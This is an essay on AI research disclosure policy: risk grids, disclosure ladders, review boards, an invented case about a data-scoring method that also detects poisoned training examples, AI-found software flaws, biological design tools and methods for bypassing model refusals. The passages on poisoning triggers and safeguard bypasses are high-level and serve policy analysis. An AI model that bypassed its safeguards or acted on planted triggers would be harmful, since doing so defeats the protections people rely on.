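2. Average the likelihood scores and, separately, the consequence scores.
3. Convert the two averages into "anchored" scores, using the forms that come with the framework.
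4. Find the matching risk group on a five-by-five grid.
5. Read off the recommended action for that group.

| Risk group | What RAND recommends |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed with the research, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

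In the worked example, a project with an anchored likelihood of 3 and an anchored consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group. The team may continue, but it leaves the methodology and sensitive datasets out of the publication. The risk group is the managers' main consideration, but they also read the team's written answers to learn about the project's benefits, because the scores measure only risk.

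The grid is least reliable for unlikely catastrophes. RAND adapted its likelihood scale from a US intelligence directive and merged the directive's two lowest bands, which run up to 20 percent. A chance of one in 10,000 and a chance of one in 100 therefore both score 1. If the harm were a million deaths, the first would mean 100 expected deaths and the second 10,000. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid blurs such differences, and they advise managers to use careful judgment, and perhaps calculate expected harm directly, when an event is improbable but severe. A board most needs help with these cases, so the grid is more useful for sorting ordinary projects than for deciding the hardest ones.

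An AI company would also have to change RAND's definition of a hazard, which focuses on information that people could misuse with little or no modification and that would pose a significant threat. A cheaper way to train models doesn't fit this definition, because someone would have to train a model with it and then use that model to do harm. A team that filled in the forms conscientiously could therefore give the method a low score, even if the company believed that speeding up the field was dangerous.

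### The possible decisions

A board has more choices than RAND's table suggests. They run roughly from most to least open.

| Decision | What outsiders receive | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The paper, code, data and any weights | Nobody can take it back |
| Omission of details | The finding, without the steps or data that misuse requires | Skilled readers fill the gap, while honest ones can't check the result |
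| Delay | Everything, later | Someone else publishes first, or the date keeps moving |
| Notice to affected parties first | An early warning for those who can fix the problem, then publication | No one can fix it, or a recipient leaks it |
| Structured access | Use of a model, tool or dataset on the holder's conditions | Users may work out what the holder withheld |
| Sharing with named recipients | Copies for a short list of people | Any copy can leak, and the list favours the well connected |
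| No publication | Nothing | Others rediscover the result, and defenders get no warning |

Boards can combine these. They might publish a finding immediately, delay the code by three months, and never release a dataset.

Navaie arranges the choices in a "disclosure ladder" with four levels. At L0, researchers release their code, evaluation methods, aggregate results and any data they legally can. At L1, they publish but redact sensitive prompts, weights or attack details. At L2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders, who can try to replicate the work or find faults in it. At L3, they announce that the material exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it when the risk has fallen or a defence is ready.

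The ladder is based on the idea that researchers can often publish their evidence without publishing the capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. The distinction is useful when researchers claim that a model is safe, but less useful when the method is itself the discovery. The ladder also has no level for permanent secrecy, because L3 is for work that will eventually be released, and no separate level for warning affected parties first. A board that used the ladder would need to add both levels.

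The Twist and Microsoft work is a good example of tiered access, in which different people receive different amounts of material. The bird flu reviewers of 2011 had no such system. The journal *Science* published the study in October 2025 with its main findings open to everyone. The researchers deposited the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it.

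The screening companies also benefited from the delay, because the researchers worked with them on software patches before publication. This makes the case more like a software flaw than like most AI research. The patches improved screening a good deal, but the updated tools still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work.

Tiered access takes money and staff. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the National Academies' workshop that academics and small start-ups could not afford to build such systems and that governments would need to help pay. Other participants asked who would decide which users were legitimate. Biologists at a famous university will find it easier to prove their credentials than those at an unknown laboratory in a poor country, who may need access more urgently. Sharing copies with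 officials is also risky. An expert whom RAND consulted warned that it is very hard to control where information goes once the government has it, even if it is shared on a need-to-know basis.

EvolutionaryScale instead removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM3, so everyone received the same less capable model. The company didn't have to vet users, but Sofroniew acknowledged that the removal made the model less useful to people working on vaccines. A developer also has to make this decision before training, so a review of the finished paper comes too late.

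### Appeal, record and second look

Under Navaie's proposal, a committee that wants to restrict a release must complete and sign a form with five parts. Members describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate how plausible and how large the harm is, and consider whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. They then choose a level on the ladder and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to withhold. At RAND, by contrast, managers can halt a project at any stage if they judge the risk too severe.

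The committee then publicly logs the level of restriction, the types of material withheld, the review date and the names of the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the decision on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee wasn't independent enough, or the review date has passed. A new committee considers the challenge, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision. RAND's arrangements are more private. Atanda and colleagues suggest internal logs, channels for researchers' feedback and perhaps anonymised summaries of cases.

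Navaie's log would let outsiders see how often a company withholds work and on whose authority, but it could also reveal part of the secret, as the absence of fission papers did in 1942. If an entry recorded that a company had withheld a training method because of its large efficiency gain, rivals would learn that such a method existed and was worth looking for. The problem is smaller for a list of harmful prompts, since everyone already knows such prompts exist. For training methods, a company could publish a vaguer entry and show the full one to an outside auditor.

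An outsider who appeals a restriction has seen only the log entry. The author knows the details but works for the company and may be reluctant to appeal. An author's appeal should therefore go to people who have no say over the author's pay or promotion.

The second review of a restriction fails mostly because people neglect it. Nobody at the company suffers if the restriction stays in place for another year, and the employee who remembered the review date may have left. One remedy is to have the restriction expire unless the committee renews it. The committee can also agree on events that would trigger an earlier review, such as a rival publishing the same result or a defence becoming available.

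Work should also be reviewed again after publication. A participant at the National Academies' workshop pointed out that people sometimes find uses for a tool that its designers could not have anticipated, such as using AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting protein structures, to help design new proteins. If a later review finds a dangerous use, the company can restrict the next version of the tool and warn anyone at risk.

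### Who should sit on the board

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) proposes modelling AI review on institutional biosafety committees, which oversee genetic engineering at American research institutions. Each institution would have a committee of at least seven people, including experts in AI design and programming and at least one member of the community with no ties to the institution. As AI systems became more capable, another member would speak "for" them. The committee would sort projects into four risk groups and refer the most serious to a federal committee.

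Jordan's lowest group includes video games that adjust to the player. The second includes autocorrect, because it might weaken people's ability to write, and the fourth includes superintelligent systems beyond human control. This kind of ranking works for biologists because they can class a microbe by how sick it makes people and whether a treatment exists. A training method is harder to place, since the same method could improve a game or the most powerful model in the world. A publication reviewer needs to know what readers could build, but Jordan's groups describe what a system might do to people who encounter it.

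The federal tier's prospects were uncertain even in 2019. Jordan modelled it on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the National Institutes of Health, which had held public hearings on the most worrying experiments. That April, the institutes had turned the committee into a forum for discussing new technologies more broadly.

The proposals differ most on how independent the reviewers must be. Biosafety committees must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, so Jordan's committee would be larger but could have fewer outsiders. Navaie would require at least the project leader, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. If the subject is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team, unless the work supports a claim to reduce catastrophic risk or to justify a deployment. RAND's managers call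 in a board of internal and external experts when a case looks especially new, severe or hard to judge, but the board only advises them.

An AI company could take something from each. The review board needs someone who can run the code, someone who understands attackers, a specialist in the field at risk, and someone who knows the published literature well enough to identify what is new. The author should answer questions and then leave before the vote, which is stricter than Navaie's rule. Members should not report to the head of a product team whose launch depends on the result. If the chief executive can overrule the board, the company should at least require a written reason and send it to the directors.

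Outside members have to keep unreleased work confidential, and each one adds to the risk of a leak like that of Ralph Merkle's cipher paper. But there would be much less reason to have outsiders if their confidentiality agreement also stopped them from revealing that the company had ignored them.

Most review boards have to worry about an employer that wants work approved, but an AI company that gains from secrecy may want its board to restrict publication. Navaie's ladder makes this conflict harder to spot because it covers both dangerous information and legitimate commercial secrets. A board can separate the two by recording whether it would restrict the work on safety grounds alone. If it wouldn't, the company may still keep the work as a trade secret, but it shouldn't present that decision as a safety measure.

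Jordan also says that existing boards have become slow and bureaucratic, been captured by powerful interests, and been evaded by researchers who thought them unfair. Evading review is particularly easy in computing. Anthony Gitter, who studies computational biology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies' workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about journals and just post their models online. A company's board has more control over the company's staff than a journal does, but if it takes three months to review a harmless paper, staff will learn to describe their work in ways that avoid review.

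### An invented case, from submission to decision

Suppose a team at an AI company finds a way to score each training example by how much it changes a model's behaviour. By discarding low-scoring examples, the team can train an equally good model with $20 million of computing power instead of $40 million. The scores also help find poisoned examples, which an attacker plants in the training data to make the model misbehave when a secret cue appears. The team's detector catches 85 percent of them, compared with 60 percent for the best public method. The team wants to publish a paper and all its code.

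The project began as security research, and its leader answered "no" to the screening question. By the eighth week the savings in training costs were apparent, and the second form recorded them. The triage manager has a trigger question about training costs, so the paper goes to the board.

An engineer on the board runs the code on small models and confirms that it saves about half the computing power, but nobody has the budget to repeat the test at full size. The security specialist can't think of a terrorist or criminal who would benefit directly. The main users would be other AI companies and well-funded governments, which could build the same models for half the money or stronger ones for the same money. Two public papers use similar scores, but neither saves more than 10 percent. A good team could use the code within days, or rebuild the method from the paper in about a month. There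 is no defence to prepare. If the company stays silent, everyone else will keep missing 40 percent of poisoned examples.

The board first considers publishing the detector without the training method. The engineer explains that this won't work, because the detector needs the scores and anyone who has the scores can discard the low-scoring examples. Sharing the code with safety teams at other companies is no better, since their colleagues are the most likely to use it for cheaper training. The company could host the detector and let outsiders upload a dataset and receive a list of suspicious examples without seeing the scores. University researchers might accept that, but rival companies are unlikely to hand over their training data.

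Two members now disagree. The first would publish everything. She expects a rival to find the method within three months, so withholding it would gain little time and leave other developers less protected. The second expects rediscovery to take a year and thinks a year of slower progress would give safety researchers valuable time.

The board could narrow the first part of this disagreement by asking how close the two public papers are to the full method and whether former employees know about the method. But even if both members settled on six months, she would still doubt his belief that slower progress makes people safer. They can't resolve that by rereading the paper. The company's leaders should have adopted a policy on it beforehand, because otherwise the answer will depend on who is on the board that week.

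The finance director, who is not a member, points out that secrecy would give the company a cost advantage over its competitors on every large training run. The chair asks members to answer as if the company had no competitors and records that the finance director raised the point.

The board settles on a compromise. The team may immediately publish the test set and its results on poisoned data. The company will host the detector for outside researchers but hold back the method and code for six months, or until another group publishes a comparable saving. In the log, the board records only that it has delayed a training method, along with the review date and the members' names.

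The lead author appeals and shows the new panel that one of the public teams has since released code that does most of the scoring. The panel cuts the delay to three months. In the tenth week, a university group posts a method that saves 40 percent. The company publishes the paper and code the next day, with the original submission date.

The delay added ten weeks, which the second member counts as time gained for safety work. The first points out that rival companies, which never uploaded their data, spent those ten weeks using the weaker detector.

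## Does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a dangerous result can help people who want to misuse it, but it can also help people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge which effect is larger. They wrote during the argument over GPT-2, when both sides were borrowing ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Teams that published similar models replied that attackers could build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these ideas suited software but might not suit AI.

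### The five factors

The framework is for assessing whether publication would increase or reduce deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so a board might decide that a paper is bad for security and still have good reason to publish it.

The answer depends largely on whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. Another research group might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group would. This rule is sensible for people writing a shared standard, but a single company's board can't control its rivals and still needs an honest estimate of how long withholding a result would keep it secret.

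Attackers must also be able to use the published work, which means finding it, understanding it, and supplying whatever it leaves out, such as money, equipment or practical skill. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in the zone depends on what the developer releases. An insight is most useful to skilled groups that were already close to it, code to less skilled groups, and model weights to people who can't afford to train a model.

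Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Three more factors determine how much good publication does them:

- how much effort people will put into finding a defence once they know about the problem
- whether an effective defence exists, which depends partly on whether the weakness is superficial or built into the system
- how easily the defence spreads, since a company can change its website for everyone at once but can't change a million people's locks

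### Why software is a favourable case

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. The maintainer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because there are always flaws to find. Keeping a flaw secret therefore protects users less than it seems to.

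In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the custom of his own field, but locks can't be patched like software, and the only complete remedy was to replace them. With nuclear weapons, defenders gain almost nothing from publication, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build stronger shelters.

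Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to locks than to software, because AI systems can stand in for people in social life. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The scam worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Detectors help only somewhat. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that once a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Detecting fake voices might also mean monitoring everyone's calls.

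In such cases the defenders are often large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and could make the discovery themselves. Many attackers could not, so they would learn more from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases.

Their examples are mostly about impersonation, and they wrote years before AI systems could find, confirm and repair real software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys the published evidence and a decade of public records, finds that AI systems could do all of this by October 2025. When an AI system finds a flaw in a program, the comparison with software security applies directly. The framework therefore remains more useful than the overall conclusion, because a board can apply it to one kind of result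 at a time.

### Attempts and successes

A simple model shows how the factors interact:

harmful successes = attempts × success rate

The number of extra attack attempts that publication causes depends mainly on what attackers already know and what they are able to use. How far the success rate of attacks falls depends on how much effort goes into a defence, how good it is and how widely it is used. All the numbers below are invented.

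| What happens | Attempts in a year | Success rate | Harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the result secret | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| It publishes, and defences halve the success rate | 1,300 | 1% | 13 |
| It publishes, and no defence arrives | 1,300 | 2% | 26 |

Publication raises attempts by 30 percent here, so it reduces harm only if defences cut the success rate by more than about 23 percent.

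Defences also take time to reach everyone. Suppose attackers spread their attempts evenly over the year and everyone receives the defence on the same day. Attacks succeed at a rate of 26 a year before that day and 13 a year after it. If the defence arrives after three months, the year's total is about 16. If it arrives after nine months, the total is about 23, which is worse than not publishing. The break-even point is about six and a half months. Publication looks better over several years, since the defence keeps working.

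Slow adoption has a similar effect. If the defence is ready at once but only some people install it, about 46 percent must install it for publication to break even. Real attackers would look for people who hadn't installed it, so the true figure would be higher.

Keeping the method secret also carries risks, because attackers may find it on their own. If they found it after six months and nobody had prepared a defence, secrecy would lead to 23 successful attacks in the year instead of 20. Publishing could then lead to fewer successful attacks than secrecy, even if the defence took nine months.

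A stolen password and an epidemic each count as one success in the model, so a board also has to consider how much harm each success would do. A published method might also make each attempt more likely to work. If it raised the success rate to 3 percent and no new defence was in place, there would be 39 successes.

### Three kinds of result

The answers differ a good deal between software flaws, biological design tools and methods for making models misbehave.

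| | Software flaws | Biological design tools | Methods for making models misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Increasingly, as AI makes flaws cheap to find | Often, since many tools are already open | Sometimes, and some models refuse little to begin with |
| Can they use it? | Skilled ones can, sometimes within hours | Only with laboratory skill and materials | Often, if the method is just a prompt |
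| Who will work on a defence? | Maintainers, many of them overloaded | Biosecurity specialists and DNA suppliers | Mainly the model's developer |
| Does a good defence exist? | Usually, a patch | Only partial ones | Only partial ones |
| Does it spread easily? | Quickly to some users, slowly to others | Slowly | At once on a hosted model, poorly with open weights |

### Software flaws found by AI

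In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American companies early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. The model was much better at finding flaws than anything the public could use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 companies that had the model with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from its products. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies.

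Attackers could read all of these disclosures, but there is no evidence that they exploited the additional flaws. Both before and after the launch, the companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with other large companies, roughly in line with disclosures. Because exploited flaws are so rare, Mosk can rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate rise. The data also do not show whether customers installed the fixes.

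These companies could repair their own code, which is probably a large part of why it went well. The results are worse when the finder has to persuade someone else to make the repair. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 5 to 26 percent of reports sent in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 percent of reports from more selective programmes. The programmes also differ in what they search and how serious the flaws are, so bulk reporting may not fully explain the difference.

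Maintainers also have to deal with many worthless reports, and drawing attention to a problem doesn't produce a defence if they are too busy to read about it. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool, ended their rewards for reporting flaws, and that Google stopped accepting new reports to its open-source programme on 1 October 2026.

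AI also makes attackers more likely to find a flaw themselves. Security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If ten people had already reported the flaw, attackers may have found it too.

Sources disagree about whether attackers are getting faster. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports figures from VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, showing that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no such change, with a median of two to five days in every year since 2022. But they looked only at flaws that a US government agency listed as exploited within 90 days, so they would largely miss slower attacks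 becoming faster. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, about the same proportion as for other flaws.

A flaw in Java, a programming language used by about 90 percent of the largest American companies, shows how unevenly a fix can spread. The security start-up Calif found the flaw with an OpenAI model for less than $200 (Mediasat, *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it*, 2026). Calif warned major software companies and intelligence agencies in five countries (Volz and Freedman, *AI helps find major security bug in Java*), and Oracle released a patch on 17 November 2026.

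Two days later, attackers were already trying to use the flaw, though Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported no confirmed successes. According to GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026), Red Hat's main operating system and the stable versions of Debian, another widely used system, still had no fix that day. Users of both could at least switch off the faulty feature. Calif's chief executive expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years.

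Attackers often don't need a new flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) finds that known flaws and slow patching remain central to attacks on companies, and suggests that AI may help defenders most by speeding up repairs. Hurried repairs are also risky. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) mention November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations as a sign that rushed patches were breaking things, although Volz and Freedman say the explanations so far seemed relatively benign.

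Formal models differ on whether discovery or repair is the bottleneck. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), AI finds flaws faster than staff can repair them, and the backlog leaves systems exposed. In a numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), patching is fast, but slow discovery lets exploitation grow without limit. Both situations seem to exist. Many open-source maintainers are short of time for repairs, whereas the Glasswing companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before and benefited from finding more.

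### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data to predict and design things such as proteins. Scientists use them to work on vaccines and cancer treatments, but some could also help someone make a dangerous biological agent.

Many AI-enabled biological tools are already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that identified 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. About 13 of the 57 had high misuse potential, and eight of those were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study, which found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent of 375 tools. Withholding a new tool may therefore achieve little unless it is clearly better than what attackers can already download.

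The need for laboratory skill is a much bigger obstacle to attackers. A design is harmless until somebody makes it, which takes materials, equipment and practice. General AI assistants may be reducing this obstacle by helping less experienced people plan and interpret experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI systems can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but larger studies are needed to confirm this.

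Biological attacks are especially hard to defend against. The human body can't be patched like software, and a vaccine may take years to develop or never arrive; HIV still has none. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, which is the closest biology has to a central fix, but screening still misses some dangerous designs, even after Twist and Microsoft's improvements.

Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers got around this safeguard by training a model further on data from harmful viruses.

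*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, supports keeping the most dangerous abilities out of widely available models while letting accredited researchers use them after identity checks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adds that governments may also have to prepare society for wide access to capable tools, which is worthwhile however good the restrictions are. Until that preparation is well advanced, the invented case with no defence and 26 successes is a better guide to biology than the case with 13. A successful biological attack could also do far more harm than a computer break-in, so the argument for withholding is stronger in biology.

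### Methods for making models misbehave

Researchers also publish ways to get round a model's safeguards, either through what a user types or by training the model further. A company that hosts its model can deploy a defence for all users at once, but it may not have a complete defence. It can block the exact wording in a paper, but if the weakness comes from how the model learned to refuse, a slightly different wording may work.

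The value to an attacker of a published method for bypassing a model's refusals depends on which other models are available. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, reports that some models freely provide high-risk information while others refuse harmless science. An attacker can choose a permissive model, so a published method helps most when it works on a model more capable than any of the permissive ones.

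That advantage may not last long. Lbath and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 developed complete software exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. A way to bypass Mythos Preview's safeguards would have been most valuable to attackers during those four months.

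Marshall and colleagues also separate the small amount of biological information that could contribute to a catastrophe from the much larger amount that is useful and safe. Developers could use this distinction to restrict less information. If a hosted model never learned the most dangerous material, someone who bypasses its refusals will extract less from it.

The harm from these methods is less well documented than the harm from software flaws. Security firms and government agencies keep public lists of flaws that attackers have used, but usually only the company hosting a chatbot can see how people misuse it. Coordinated disclosure still makes sense for a hosted model. For open-weight models, researchers could publish how often a method works and withhold any ready-made tool.

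### Objections to withholding

Critics say that secrecy also keeps information from defenders. A developer rarely knows everyone who could help with a defence, and it may leave out people who need one. Mosk warns that Glasswing's restrictions create a gap in software security between countries, because Chinese and Russian companies could not use the model to find flaws in their own software. Independent researchers had no access either.

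A developer can answer part of this objection by telling selected defenders. The Glasswing companies found and fixed more flaws even though Anthropic had not given everyone the model, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June 2026. Some of the benefit also reached outsiders indirectly. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. But selective sharing works only if the developer can identify the people who need to know. If thousands of strangers have to change something themselves, the objection is right and the developer will eventually have to tell the public.

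Another objection is that reviewers can't predict how people will use a result. Some people thought GPT-2 would be of little use for disinformation because its text was hard to steer, but other researchers soon built models that could write to a given headline. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that reviewers should assess the whole line of research instead of a single paper, and consider what later versions are likely to do. This would have caught the problem with GPT-2, but it could also lead a board to withhold far too much. Research on image generation, for example, later helped people make fake pornography but also has many harmless uses. Reviewers can reasonably plan for the obvious next improvement, but they would do better to publish and check again later if their concern is about more remote improvements.

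Finally, partial publication can draw attention to what the developer left out. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Even a patch is a clue, since it shows which code was faulty. Anand used a language model to help turn the public patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Secrets also leak before anything is published. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Calif announced the Java flaw early because word of it had leaked, and that the same thing had happened a month before with its discovery in PHP, another programming language.

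The reply is to hold back only what would take others a long time to rebuild, and to have the defence ready before giving any hint. Calif published code that triggers the Java fault but withheld its attacks on particular products, each of which needs separate work. On 30 November, CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation. Withholding the attacks may have helped, or the flaw may be hard to use. Holding back only part of the work won't help with a training method that can be described in a paragraph, so a board worried about one has to choose between publishing it and saying nothing.

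## Should advances in AI capability be withheld to slow the field?

In the invented case, one member of the review board wanted to withhold a training method because it would speed up other developers. Anyone who withholds a result for this reason must believe that publishing speeds up the field and that a faster field is more dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined both beliefs in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that if a single developer became more open, progress would plausibly speed up, especially if the developer shared theory or better ways of working instead of a finished product. A training method fits that description. But he expected the effect to be modest. A general rule requiring openness might even slow progress, because companies might invest less in ideas they couldn't keep to themselves.

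### The case for withholding

Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control advanced systems. Bostrom doubted that safety work would speed up along with the rest of the field. Safety researchers are likely to share most of their work anyway, so they would gain less from extra openness than other researchers.

He was more worried that openness narrows the gap between competitors. Developers who all have the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. If a safeguard takes six months to build and test once the rest of a system works, a developer with a year's lead can wait for it, but one with two months' lead can't unless it is willing to let a less careful developer get there first. The same problem arises if the safeguard makes the system slower or less capable.

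Some prominent developers came to agree that openness was a mistake. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as expecting it to become "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Other observers noticed that companies became secretive at about the time their models became commercially valuable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on controlling advanced AI, had much less to sell. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This policy required a justification for each release, whereas Navaie's proposal requires a committee to justify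 each restriction.

Only part of MIRI's reasoning was about slowing the field. It worried that its theories might help others build more capable systems. It also thought that its half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time its researchers could spend on new work. It had noticed, too, that researchers avoided whole lines of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results were safe to share. Researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private.

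MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism, and show donors that its work was worth funding. It thought the policy would speed up its research enough to make up for this, but its evidence was mostly its own researchers' accounts of how they worked. Outsiders can't judge how much capability research the policy prevented, since they don't know what MIRI withheld.

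By 2024 MIRI was moving towards policy and public outreach. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, arguing that if alignment work couldn't be sped up, capabilities work would have to be slowed down. Keeping one small institute's papers private does little to slow capabilities work.

### The case for publishing

A developer finds out quickly if its model is less capable than it thought, because the model fails at tasks. It can be wrong about safety for much longer. Bostrom therefore thought that outside criticism might help safety research more than capability research. Outsiders may also care more about safety than capability, since everyone benefits from safety, whereas the developer gets most of the profit from a more capable product.

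If a company withholds a training method, outside researchers can still test its hosted model's answers, but they can't repeat the training to check claims about the method. If one of those claims is wrong, the company may build its next model on a mistake that no outsider had the chance to catch. Some safety problems may also appear only in very capable models, so researchers who have to work on weaker ones could miss them.

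Secrecy also concentrates power. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people were justifiably afraid of leaving the most powerful AI in a few hands. Elon Musk similarly justified founding OpenAI by arguing that nobody could dominate if everyone had AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent defender of open models, called their benefits for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity "overwhelming" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

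Sharing AI methods spreads power unevenly. Bostrom pointed out that once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and rich companies and governments have most of it. He also warned that having many independent developers might make it harder to agree on limits. But a secret method gives its owner a further advantage, which the public may not know about.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 about models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason they gave for secrecy was competitive advantage. Many worried about power and progress building up out of public view. The interviewers had approached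 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

If advanced AI would cure diseases, slowing progress also harms people who die before the cures arrive. Bostrom noted that almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so even a short delay matters a great deal to someone who puts people alive today first. But someone who gives equal weight to future generations would accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about a paper and still vote differently.

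Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and plans, but was much more doubtful about sharing algorithms and code. A developer can often disclose one kind of information without the other. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published figures on its progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, without publishing the methods behind them.

### How much time does secrecy buy?

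Suppose a company withholds a result, and *k* other teams are each looking for it. Each would take *m* months on average to find it alone. If a team is equally likely to succeed in any month, however long it has already been looking, its monthly rate of discovery is 1/*m*. The rates of independent teams add up to *k*/*m*, so the expected wait until the first discovery is:

expected delay = *m* / *k*

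If five teams would each take 20 months on average to find a result, their combined rate is 5/20 per month, or one discovery every four months. If the first team to find the result publishes it, the company's decision to withhold it has delayed the field by four months on average.

The delay can differ widely from the average. The chance that nobody has found the result after *t* months is e^(−*kt*/*m*). With five teams that would each take 20 months on average, there is an even chance that somebody will find it within about 2.8 months, and a 5 percent chance that nobody will find it within a year.

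| Teams looking | Average time for each alone | Expected delay | Chance the secret lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 months | 20 months | 55% |
| 2 | 20 months | 10 months | 30% |
| 5 | 20 months | 4 months | 5% |
| 10 | 20 months | 2 months | 0.2% |
| 5 | 60 months | 12 months | 37% |

Withholding a result slows the field most when the result is surprising and few people are looking for it. The more common kind of result is probably the next obvious improvement to a popular method, and withholding one of those causes very little delay.

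Secrets also get out in ways this formula omits, such as leaks. If a leak would take 12 months on average, it adds 1/12 to the combined rate, and the expected delay falls from four months to three. Some leaks happen much faster. Björkegren recounts that Meta announced its Llama model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. The weights were public by 3 March.

Bostrom noted that ideas also spread when staff change employers. Someone who joins a rival knowing only that an approach worked could persuade the rival to put twenty people on it.

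The teams also aren't independent. They read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so all five may be following the same wrong lead. In that case, the delay will be longer than four months because they are equivalent to fewer than five independent teams. If someone then publishes the missing clue, several teams may find the answer in the same week.

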